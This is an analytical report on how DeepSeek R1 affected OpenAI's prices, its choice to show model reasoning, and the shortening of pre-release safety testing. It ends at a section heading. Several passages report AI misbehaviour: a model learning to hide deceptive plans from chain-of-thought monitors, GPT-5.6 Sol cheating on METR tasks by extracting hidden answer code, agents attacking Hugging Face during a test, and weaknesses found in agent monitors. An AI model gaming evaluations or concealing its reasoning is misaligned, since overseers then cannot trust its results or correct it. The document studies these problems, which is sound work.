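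The case for R1's influence is weaker at Microsoft, which had another reason to improve Copilot. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot users can access OpenAI's world class o1 reasoning model* notes that the company offered access to o1 while users were complaining about a Copilot redesign that some called a step backward.

### What OpenAI charged developers

OpenAI launched o1-mini in September 2024 at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. It launched o3-mini at $1.10 and $4.40. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches o3-mini reasoning model in ChatGPT and the API*, OpenAI advertised o3-mini as 63% cheaper than o1-mini and 93% cheaper than o1.

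OpenAI also cut the price of o1-mini. Its developer page for the model, *o1-mini*, lists the same prices as o3-mini, $1.10 and $4.40. The page doesn't date the change, but Indie Hackers' *OpenAI has released o3-mini. Here's what to know*, published about a day after the launch, already gives the two models the same price. OpenAI therefore seems to have made the cut around the launch, since a 63% saving makes sense only against o1-mini's old price.

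*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) claims that OpenAI had cut its prices "twice in recent days". The three, who work at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, wrote to a tight deadline in early February and cite no source for the claim. One of the two cuts is the o1-mini cut. The other may be the launch of o3-mini at a low price, although that isn't a cut to an existing price. OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers records no price cut in January 2025, but it also omits the o1-mini cut and an earlier cut to GPT-4o, so a second one could be missing too.

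The price of o3-mini was almost exactly double R1's ($0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens), and OpenAI may have chosen it for that reason. The match is less striking because both companies charged about four times as much for output as for input, so if one price was double, the other had to be roughly double too. OpenAI described o3-mini as "maintaining the low cost" of o1-mini. That would fit a plan to launch at o1-mini's old price and a late decision to cut both, but it would fit equally well if OpenAI had planned the cut for months.

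In *OpenAI o3-mini, now available in LLM* (2025), Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI models, reports using o3-mini to summarise a long online discussion for 3.4 cents. The model read 18,936 tokens and wrote 2,905. The same number of tokens would have cost 46 cents with o1 and 1.7 cents with R1. He notes that o3-mini cost less than half as much per token as GPT-4o, but that OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens the customer never sees. If o3-mini needs more than 2.3 times as many output tokens as GPT-4o for a task, its output costs more.

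### Falling prices before R1

*Prices Tumble*, an article from late 2024, describes a price war that was well under way before R1. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-4 Turbo in late 2023. For GPT-4o, it charged $5 and $15 in May 2024, and $2.50 and $10 by that August. Google cut the price of Gemini 1.5 Pro to $1.25 and $5. *Prices Tumble* reports that OpenAI's prices per token fell by nearly 90% between March 2023 and November 2024.

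DeepSeek had started the price war in China. It released V2 in May 2024 and soon charged $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Alibaba cut Qwen-Long to $0.06 for both input and output, ByteDance cut Doubao to $0.11, and Baidu made two of its Ernie models free.

Open weights led to some of the price cuts. After Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, Microsoft charged $5.33 and $16 for it, while the hosting company DeepInfra ran it more slowly for as little as $2.70. Several start-ups were also designing chips to run such models more cheaply.

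Reasoning models were the one part of the market that had recently become more expensive. OpenAI charged six times as much for o1-preview as for GPT-4o. R1 brought heavy price competition to these models.

### How large a cut the trend predicts

If OpenAI's prices fall by 90% in 20 months, and by the same proportion every month, the share of the original price left after t months is 0.1^(t/20). That is a fall of about 11% a month, or 75% a year. OpenAI launched o3-mini 4.6 months after o1-mini, so on this trend the output price should have fallen by 41%, from $12 for o1-mini to about $7 for o3-mini.

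When OpenAI launched o3-mini, it claimed that its price per token had fallen 95% since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That is a slightly faster trend, at about 80% a year, and predicts a price of about $6.50 for o1-mini, compared with the actual price of $4.40. On either trend, OpenAI would have reached $4.40 three or four months later.

R1 could have brought the cut forward by roughly those three or four months. But a steady trend is an average of sudden cuts and long periods without any, so a single early cut doesn't need a special cause. The table applies the 20-month trend to the output prices of four OpenAI models.

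| Model and period | Months | Predicted cut | Actual cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May to August 2024 | 3 | 29% | 33% |
| o1-mini, September 2024 to January 2025 | 4.6 | 41% | 63% |
| o3, April to June 2025 | 1.8 | 19% | 80% |
| o1, December 2024 to September 2026 | 21 | 91% | none |

The gap for o1-mini is larger than that for GPT-4o before R1, but much smaller than that for o3 five months after R1. On this evidence, R1 may well have made the o1-mini cut earlier or deeper, but the trend accounts for most of the cut.

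Prices per token also don't reflect differences in quality. In OpenAI's tests, o3-mini at its medium setting matched o1 in mathematics, coding and science, so customers who needed o1 only for those subjects saw the price fall by 93% in about six weeks. R1 could have affected o3-mini's price but not its quality, because OpenAI had previewed the model in December, before R1's release.

The largest cut came on 10 June 2025, when OpenAI lowered o3's price per million tokens from $10 to $2 for input and from $40 to $8 for output. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who credited engineering work that made the model cheaper to run. VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces 80% price drop for o3, its most powerful reasoning model* (2025) reports that Altman's stated aim was to encourage people to experiment, and it lists Google and Anthropic as rivals alongside DeepSeek. For the eight weeks before the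 cut, o3's output price had been 18 times R1's. The new output price was just below the $10 that Google charged for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that Google was the more immediate target. OpenAI again cited efficiency when it cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models in July 2026, three weeks after their launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

### Prices at other companies

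Other companies' prices mostly did not fall after R1's release, which suggests that it did not start a general price war. The table gives prices per million tokens read and written. The later prices are from June 2025, except DeepSeek's, which are from February.

| Product | Before R1 | After R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, small reasoning model (o1-mini, then o3-mini) | $3 / $12 | $1.10 / $4.40 |
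| OpenAI, large reasoning model (o1, then o3) | $15 / $60 | $2 / $8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $2.50 / $10 |
| Google, Gemini Pro (1.5, then 2.5) | $1.25 / $5 | $1.25 / $10 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 4) | $3 / $15 | $3 / $15 |
| DeepSeek, V3 | $0.14 / $0.27 | $0.27 / $1.09 |

Anthropic kept its price the same, and Google charged twice as much for output from its new Pro model as for the old one. The new versions were better, so customers may still have got more for their money. Google did compete at the low-priced end, introducing discounted ways to use Gemini in the weeks after DeepSeek's assistant became popular, according to The News International's *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%*.

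DeepSeek itself raised V3's output price from 2 yuan to 8 yuan on 8 February 2025, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025). The lower price had been a 45-day promotion that began when the model launched in December 2024. Later in February, DeepSeek announced discounts of up to 75% at off-peak hours, when its chips would otherwise have been less busy. The full discount would only have returned V3's output price to 2 yuan. ByteDance released Doubao-1.5-pro two days after R1, reportedly at a fiftieth of GPT-4o's price, but that was too soon for the model to be a response.

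### Why OpenAI showed more reasoning

R1's clearest effect was on whether users could see a model's reasoning. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought, the working that leads to an answer, and showed users a model-written summary. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes the decision to several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought for safety. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning, and objected to the decision as a developer who builds on such models.

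R1 showed all of its reasoning, and so did Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, according to *Reasoning in High Gear*. On the day OpenAI launched o3-mini, its leaders promised in a Reddit Q&A to show a much more helpful and detailed version of their models' reasoning soon. They credited R1 with changing their minds, according to *o3-mini Early Days*. Companies rarely name a competitor as the reason for a change, so this is much better evidence of R1's effect than the timing of a price cut.

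OpenAI began showing more of o3-mini's reasoning within about a week, but unlike DeepSeek it gave users a processed version and kept the raw reasoning hidden (Jackson, *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, 2025). TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) called the change a possible first step towards transparency. Tangermann, in *OpenAI Seems to Be Low Key Panicking*, counted it among the signs that R1 had shaken the company.

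OpenAI held back because it worried about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The full working of a mathematics problem teaches a model a method it can use on other problems, which the answer alone mostly doesn't. DeepSeek had just trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's reasoning, and Mercer and colleagues report that two of them beat o1-mini on coding and mathematics. DeepSeek also found that distillation worked better than applying R1's reinforcement learning directly to a small model.

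Price cuts also make it cheaper for a rival to copy a model. In *What I learned this week*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel supposes that a rival would need a trillion tokens from a leading model to capture most of its ability, though he admits that he has no idea whether this is right. That many output tokens would have cost $60 million with o1 and $4.4 million with o3-mini. Hiding the reasoning makes each copied answer less useful, so an incumbent that matched an entrant on both price and visible reasoning would give up both protections.

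### Reasoning as a safety check

A model that intends to deceive a user may write down its plan before acting on it. OpenAI said it might, for example, monitor the chain of thought for signs that the model is manipulating someone. It argued that this works only if the model can express its thoughts in unaltered form, so the company couldn't train the model to make its chain of thought follow company policies or please users. A model that is penalized for writing down a deceptive plan may learn to leave out the plan and deceive anyway.

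This gives OpenAI a reason other than profit to hide raw reasoning. A company that shows a model's full reasoning to millions of people will want it to be polite and harmless, and may train the model to make it so. R1's visible reasoning, for instance, contained much of the harmful material that counted against it on HarmBench. A separate summary lets the developer clean up what people see without changing the reasoning itself.

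When a developer shows only a processed version of a model's reasoning, outsiders have to trust the developer. A researcher with R1's weights can read what the model wrote before it gave a dangerous answer, or check whether its reasoning mentions being tested. With o3-mini, the same researcher sees a version that OpenAI has processed, which may leave out the most worrying parts. More detailed summaries help users find wrong assumptions in a calculation, but they are a poor tool for detecting deception.

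Customers who want to read the reasoning may also give developers a commercial reason to keep it readable. Mercer and colleagues note that R1 performed slightly worse after DeepSeek trained it to stick to one language, and ask whether a model that could think in any language and translate its reasoning afterwards would do better. A developer that shows raw reasoning would find it hard to let its model reason this way without customers noticing, but one that shows only summaries could let the raw text become unreadable, which would weaken its own monitoring without changing how the product looked. OpenAI's partial response to R1 made its models more pleasant to use without creating a commercial reason to keep the raw reasoning readable.

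### Cheap access and misuse

Lower prices help people who misuse AI in bulk. Suppose a fraudster's messages take 1,000 output tokens each, including the reasoning. For $100, the fraudster could write about 1,700 messages with o1, 23,000 with o3-mini or 46,000 with R1. Price matters much less for the rare, severe harms that worry safety researchers most. Someone who wants help making a weapon might use 100,000 output tokens, which would cost $6 with o1 and 44 cents with o3-mini. Neither price would deter them, so protection depends on whether the model refuses and whether the company notices the misuse.

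Free access lets many more people use a model, and they don't have to give the company payment details. According to *Reasoning in High Gear*, o3-mini, which OpenAI opened to free users, was also the first model the company had rated a medium risk for autonomous misuse, because of its better coding. But OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that o3-mini did about as well as GPT-4o on a standard test of harmful requests, and OpenAI said in its announcement that o3-mini did significantly better on harder requests and jailbreaks. By the company's own tests, free users got a more capable model that was at least as hard to misuse as GPT-4o.

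OpenAI was more careful with its API, where a program can send thousands of requests a minute, than with ChatGPT. Free ChatGPT users got access to o3-mini at once, but OpenAI first offered the model in the API only to selected developers who had spent at least $100.

Mercer and colleagues warn that transferring reasoning to small models could make malicious hacking and disinformation easier, because people can run these models themselves without going through a central service. They mention that people had already run one of R1's smaller versions on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, at 1.2 tokens a second. A 1,000-token message would take 14 minutes at that speed, but ordinary computers are much faster. An incumbent that matches an entrant's price may draw some users from such models to a service with filters and records of misuse, but committed criminals have little reason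 to switch.

Lower prices also make testing cheaper for outside groups. Generating 1,000 output tokens for each of 100,000 prompts would have cost $6,000 with o1 and $440 with o3-mini.

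## Whether safety testing was shortened

Cheaper tokens help outside testers only if developers give them enough time with a model before its release. On 11 April 2025, less than twelve weeks after R1 came out, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. This report is the main evidence that an established developer tested less after DeepSeek's success. There is good evidence that OpenAI gave testers less time than before, some evidence that it did so because of competition, and very little evidence that it did so because of R1.

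### The Financial Times report

Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told a newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, and that the tests had become less thorough, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 but just days with o3, which came out five days after the newspaper's story. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some had less than a week, and quotes a current tester who called this reckless and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

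Some of the complaints were about OpenAI's testers sometimes working on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development, instead of the final models. A former technical employee called this bad practice, presumably because nobody has then tested the exact model the public gets. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Another complaint was about tests that give a copy of the model extra training to reveal hidden abilities. OpenAI had promised to run these tests for misuse such as making biological weapons, but according to the Financial Times it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini mentions such a test on GPT-4o but gives no results for any newer model.

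Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. It also said that no standard required the extra training, that it followed best practice, and that it documented what it did. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson referred it to OpenAI's newly updated safety policy. OpenAI did not dispute, in either reply as reported, that testers had less time.

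The eight sources are anonymous, and any who felt rushed had a reason to complain. They may also have seen only part of the safety work. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was "very siloed" inside OpenAI, and that they could never really tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. A tester given five days to question o3 might not have known how many automated tests other teams were running. However, eight is a lot of sources for a story like this, and at least one of them was still testing models.

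Testing a near-final checkpoint can give testers more time, so the complaint about checkpoints is weaker than it sounds. If a company has a near-final version four weeks before launch and the final model one week before, testers can spend four weeks on a slightly different model or one week on the final one. The sensible compromise is to start early and repeat the most important tests on the final model. With o3-mini, OpenAI started early but didn't repeat the red teaming.

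### How unusual GPT-4 was

Six months of testing was unusually long. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, according to miclchen's collection of published testing times, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Access for outsiders then became rare. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, which predates R1, found that METR seemed to have had no special access since then, and that other evaluators seemed to have had little.

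OpenAI still invited individual red teamers. Those testing GPT-4o started in early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch on 13 May, and continued until late June. So eight months before R1, OpenAI had already cut the time between the start of red teaming and launch by more than half, and had stopped waiting for red teaming to end before launching.

If the lead time had kept shrinking at the same rate, it would have been about five weeks by April 2025. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times reported much less, so something may have sped up the decline. However, two models are a poor basis for a trend, and the figures aren't directly comparable, because the GPT-4o figure covers a whole red-teaming programme while the "days" for o3 are what particular testers got.

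### Published testing windows

The table lists some of the testing windows that developers and evaluators have published. It does not cover o3. The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* and the one for GPT-5 from METR. miclchen collected the others, mostly from system cards and METR's reports, with the help of an AI model and some spot checks. miclchen advises readers to check the originals. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

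| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Up to about seven months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited red teamers | About two and a half months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Seven days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Seven days at most |
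| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | Eight days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | Three working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | Eight days |

Six of the eight testing windows since R1 lasted about a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks. Only GPT-5's four-week window comes close. Four weeks is 20 business days, but METR's work took three weeks, and it isn't clear whether its access lasted until the release.

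The testing windows did not get steadily shorter after R1. The longest, for GPT-5, came almost seven months later, and the shortest, from Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, came a year later. Anthropic described the arrangement for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

The timing of safety tests matters as well as their length. METR had access to GPT-4.5 for the seven days before its release, so its findings could hardly have affected OpenAI's decision to launch. With GPT-5, METR shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. This was short notice, but OpenAI could still have postponed the launch if the results had been alarming.

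The clearest case of a short window limiting safety testing is Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models deceive their developers, received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February without Apollo's assessment and disclosed this in the system card.

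### What testers do with more time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reported that outside evaluators were still getting days rather than weeks of access, despite some recent improvement. It argues that longer access lets evaluators design tests for a particular model, then fix and rerun the ones that go wrong, which makes them less likely to miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there. Longer access also requires the developer to assign staff to support the testers for longer, and may disrupt its release schedule.

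Testers may be unable to make full use of the days they get. According to Axios, researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how fast it answers. Suppose a group wants to run 200 tasks ten times each, using 500,000 tokens per attempt, or a billion tokens in total. If the connection allows 100,000 tokens a minute and three groups share it equally, the work takes about 21 days, so the group could finish a third of it in a week. The developer could raise the limit by using more chips, without delaying the release, so competition to release early is a weak justification for this restriction.

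Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The Financial Times had reported almost the same complaint fifteen months earlier. Testing more capable models also costs more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a company had asked him for a harder version of a well-known hacking test. To build it, his team would have had to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, and an evaluator can't commission a test like that in a week.

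### What one window leaves out

The length of one tester's window is a poor guide to how much testing a model has had, because testers specialise. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside groups for one developer. SecureBio worked on biological risks, METR on risks such as sabotage and automated AI research, and others on hacking, deception or jailbreaks. Their windows can overlap, so nine groups with a week each might do nine weeks of work in one week, but none would have time to follow up a problem that took longer than a week to understand.

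What testers can see also matters. METR had GPT-4.5 for a week, ran quick experiments and relied partly on results that OpenAI shared. With GPT-5, it also used an AI system to read the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions. Both changes would have improved the evaluation even without the extra time. METR still did not assess GPT-5 for misuse, or for whether its goals matched OpenAI's.

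More time doesn't solve every problem in safety testing. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and to both the final version of the model and one without safeguards. METR wanted to measure the length of task that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

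METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. It also says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

Three days before R1 came out, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that safety policies focus too much on the moment of release. Pre-release checks suit a car, because the main risk is to the buyer, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still training it or using it privately. OpenAI's agents did this kind of harm in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release was no longer the important barrier.

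If he is right, longer testing before release would still miss much of the risk. The alternative is to let evaluators work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early attempts. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't question the model involved, and there was too much material to review in six days, so they had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

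### GPT-4.5, five weeks after R1

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, 38 days after R1. The company ran automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout training and a final automated check on the model it launched. Testing should work this way if automation is to make up for a shorter testing period.

But OpenAI decided not to have people red team GPT-4.5 directly. Instead, it reused two sets of attacks from the red teaming of o3-mini and Deep Research, explaining that models still did badly on them. The table shows the percentage of attacks in each set to which a model gave no unsafe answer.

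| Set of attacks | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | GPT-4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Devised for o3-mini | 50 | 63 | 26 | 51 |
| Devised for Deep Research | 40 | 68 | 61 | 46 |

o3-mini has by far the lowest score on the first set, and OpenAI explains that the red teamers had devised those attacks against o3-mini alone. The same reasoning suggests that GPT-4.5 did better than it would have done against people who were looking for its own weaknesses. About half of the attacks worked on it anyway. In this case automated tests took the place of expert probing, which counts against the automation argument.

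OpenAI had a reasonable defence because it did not consider GPT-4.5 a frontier model, and the model did worse than o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most tests of dangerous abilities. So anyone who wanted dangerous help already had better tools. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues similarly suggest that the most basic level of access for outside evaluators may be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.

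OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for chemical and biological weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. In one test, OpenAI asked questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. The released version scored zero on every stage because it refused to answer, but a version without safeguards scored 59% on one of them. OpenAI didn't report results for a version with extra training on the subject, and it conceded that such training could bring out abilities that its tests had missed. The absence of those results is consistent with what the Financial Times reported six weeks later.

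### Missing and late system cards

Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a system card. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. It noted that the announcement didn't mention safety once, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and even Meta had published system cards with their models. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits.

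Google said it had not yet published the model's card because the model was experimental, but an experimental model that anyone can use is as open to misuse as a finished one. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*, a Google manager said that the company had already tested and red teamed the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was already generally available and still had no card. Google had last published a card more than a year earlier, for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

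Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. In it, Google promised a technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous abilities. The next day, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert had called the document "meager" and "worrisome". In August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google replied that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

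If that is true, Google delayed the paperwork and may not have cut any tests. The delay would still have weakened a check on Google, because a company that has to publish its results on launch day can't launch before it has them. Users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had to rely on Google's assurances for about as long as the first users of Deep Research had to rely on OpenAI's. Outsiders also have fewer ways to check Google. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluation partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic but none with Google.

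R1 can't have started Google's lapse in publishing model cards, because Google had released Gemini 2.0 before R1 came out, and its last card was from long before Gemini 2.0. R1 could have made Google less willing to correct the lapse, but there is no direct evidence of this. Google's practice later improved. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day Google launched the model.

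### Whether testing shrank

People who test models by hand clearly had less time per model in 2025 than in 2023. The eight sources' testimony, the published testing windows and OpenAI's own account of GPT-4.5 all support this, and OpenAI did not dispute it in its replies.

The total amount of testing may have grown, because developers ran more automated tests and let more outside groups test their models. METR, for example, published its evaluation of GPT-4o in August 2024, 86 days after launch, but published its 2025 evaluations of GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on launch day. It spent at least seven weeks of 2025 testing new models for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR had less time with each model than in 2023, but a week was an improvement on early 2024, when it seems to have had no early access.

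For rare and severe harms, the loss from a short testing window probably matters more than the gain, because it leaves too little time for slow expert work that automated tests can't replace. Apollo's missing verdict on Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's old results on extra training are both examples of this loss.

### Whether competition was the cause

The Financial Times's sources blamed competition, and they were in a position to know what managers told them. Their account also fits studies from other fields, in which scientists who believed they were in a race did fewer checks. But people inside a company tend to blame unwelcome deadlines on the most obvious pressure, and there are other explanations.

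Developers now release models much more often. A company that releases a model every three months can't test each one for six months unless it always has two in testing. Giving outside testers the 20 business days that the European code recommends would take about a third of the time between releases. With frequent releases, each model differs less from the last, which is a fair reason to test each one less. But frequent releases are also partly a result of competition, so this explanation doesn't rule out the first.

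Another explanation for outside testers' limited time is that they depend on the companies' goodwill, as Axios described. They would then get little time even when competition was weak. The near absence of outside testing in late 2023 and early 2024 supports this. If competition were the whole explanation, outsiders should have had better access then, when there were fewer cheap rivals.

GPT-5 is the best evidence that competition doesn't dictate how long testers get. OpenAI had as many rivals in August 2025 as in February, yet METR got GPT-5 four weeks before release and GPT-4.5 only one week before. Most likely, both explanations apply. Competition gives companies a reason to hurry, and nothing obliges them to give testers a minimum period, so companies decide how long testers get for each launch.

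### Whether R1 was the cause

The accounts of the Financial Times story differ on which rivals OpenAI had in mind. The Decoder and City AM both name Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the pressure to open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek. It came out five days after the story and doesn't attribute this explanation to any of the eight people, so it may be the site's own guess. The other two accounts agree with each other and deserve more weight.

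R1 could have hurried o3 indirectly, through OpenAI's rivals. Meta and xAI both moved to add reasoning to their next models after R1 came out, and if their launches pressed OpenAI to release o3 sooner, part of that pressure came from DeepSeek. This explanation is plausible, but several of its steps are weakly supported, and it fits Google poorly. Google had offered a reasoning model before R1 existed, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about three weeks before o3, was by many accounts the best model in the world at the time. The strongest pressure on OpenAI that spring therefore probably owed little to DeepSeek.

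The timing also suggests that R1 did not have a large effect. OpenAI had cut its lead time by more than half before R1, and had reportedly sacrificed rigour to launch o1 in September 2024. If R1 had caused a sudden cut, testing windows should have shortened in early 2025 and recovered as the shock wore off. METR's access to OpenAI models fits this pattern, with one week for a model tested in February 2025 and four weeks for another in August. But UK AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 a year after R1, when the shock was long over.

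If OpenAI shortened any testing because of DeepSeek, it was most likely for o3-mini, the model closest in time to R1. Based on the known dates, OpenAI could have cut only a few days of that testing.

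## What companies said about DeepSeek and changed in their safety policies

OpenAI rewrote its safety policy less than three months after R1 came out. The new version lets it relax some safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. Cutting a few days from the testing of one model would matter more if the new policy also made later cuts easier. Before that change, American developers had also publicly given their views on DeepSeek. Their statements served their own interests, but some contained predictions that later events have confirmed or contradicted.

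### Whether R1 was a surprise

Amodei gave the fullest answer, in an essay published two days after chipmakers' shares fell. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that he wrote it because newcomers to the subject had matched R1 to a stereotype of cheap Chinese goods. He mainly argued that AI costs fall continually as developers find better designs, run models more efficiently and buy better chips. He called DeepSeek's V3 "an expected point" on that downward cost curve. BGR quotes his summary that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older at a much lower cost, though the savings were far smaller than people had suggested.

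Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, a LessWrong post that reproduces parts of his essay. If he meant $30 million, and training costs fell as fast as OpenAI's prices, which had been dropping by about 75% a year, a model like Sonnet would have cost roughly $9 million to $13 million seven to ten months later. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on V3's final training run, about half of what the trend predicts. That is a real achievement, but much smaller than the comparison with "billions" implied, and the difference shrinks further if Sonnet was still the better model, as Amodei claimed.

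Amodei's forecast was less accurate. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quotes him as saying that AI had reached a "crossover point" at which several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models. He said this would "rapidly cease to be true" as developers scaled up their training. Eighteen months later, Kimi K3 ranked third on a composite index of reasoning, coding and knowledge tests, behind one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, according to Taboga. Even before K3, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had a model about five points behind the best closed one. If Amodei had been right, incumbents could have waited for the pressure from cheap reasoning models to pass.

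OpenAI's Kevin Weil also played down the surprise, claiming that DeepSeek was months behind. If so, OpenAI had time for a few more weeks of tests. But he also told reporters, according to Silicon UK, that DeepSeek's success "underscores how important it is that the US wins this race". Adler and Newton feared that this belief would make developers careless. Meta said it wanted the United States, not China, to set the global standard for AI.

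Jack Clark's claim that R1 was a "one-way ratchet" in AI capabilities worldwide has held up best. American developers later released their own open-weight models, which Taboga treats as part of their response to R1.

### Whether R1 strengthened the case for chip controls

Amodei thought R1 made U.S. restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China more important, while many people took it as proof that the restrictions had failed. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while.

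Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published the same day, argued nearly the opposite. It said the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently, while American companies lost sales. The LessWrong post instead objected that China and several other countries could steal the first very powerful models. A commenter replied that those countries would probably still lack the chips to run the models on a competitive scale.

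DeepSeek's record fits both accounts. It needed unusually few chip hours, yet its chief executive complained about the chip ban. By mid-2026 the controls had clearly not kept Chinese models far from the frontier. They may have done more to limit how many customers Chinese companies could serve. Taboga reports that Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because demand exceeded its capacity, though sudden demand can also overwhelm a company with plenty of chips.

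Amodei's argument was about national power, but export controls could also affect safety testing. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful. Controls that held DeepSeek back would have given incumbents more time for tests without losing customers. But the controls don't require companies to spend that time on testing, and a company could use its lead to release even sooner.

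### The copying accusation

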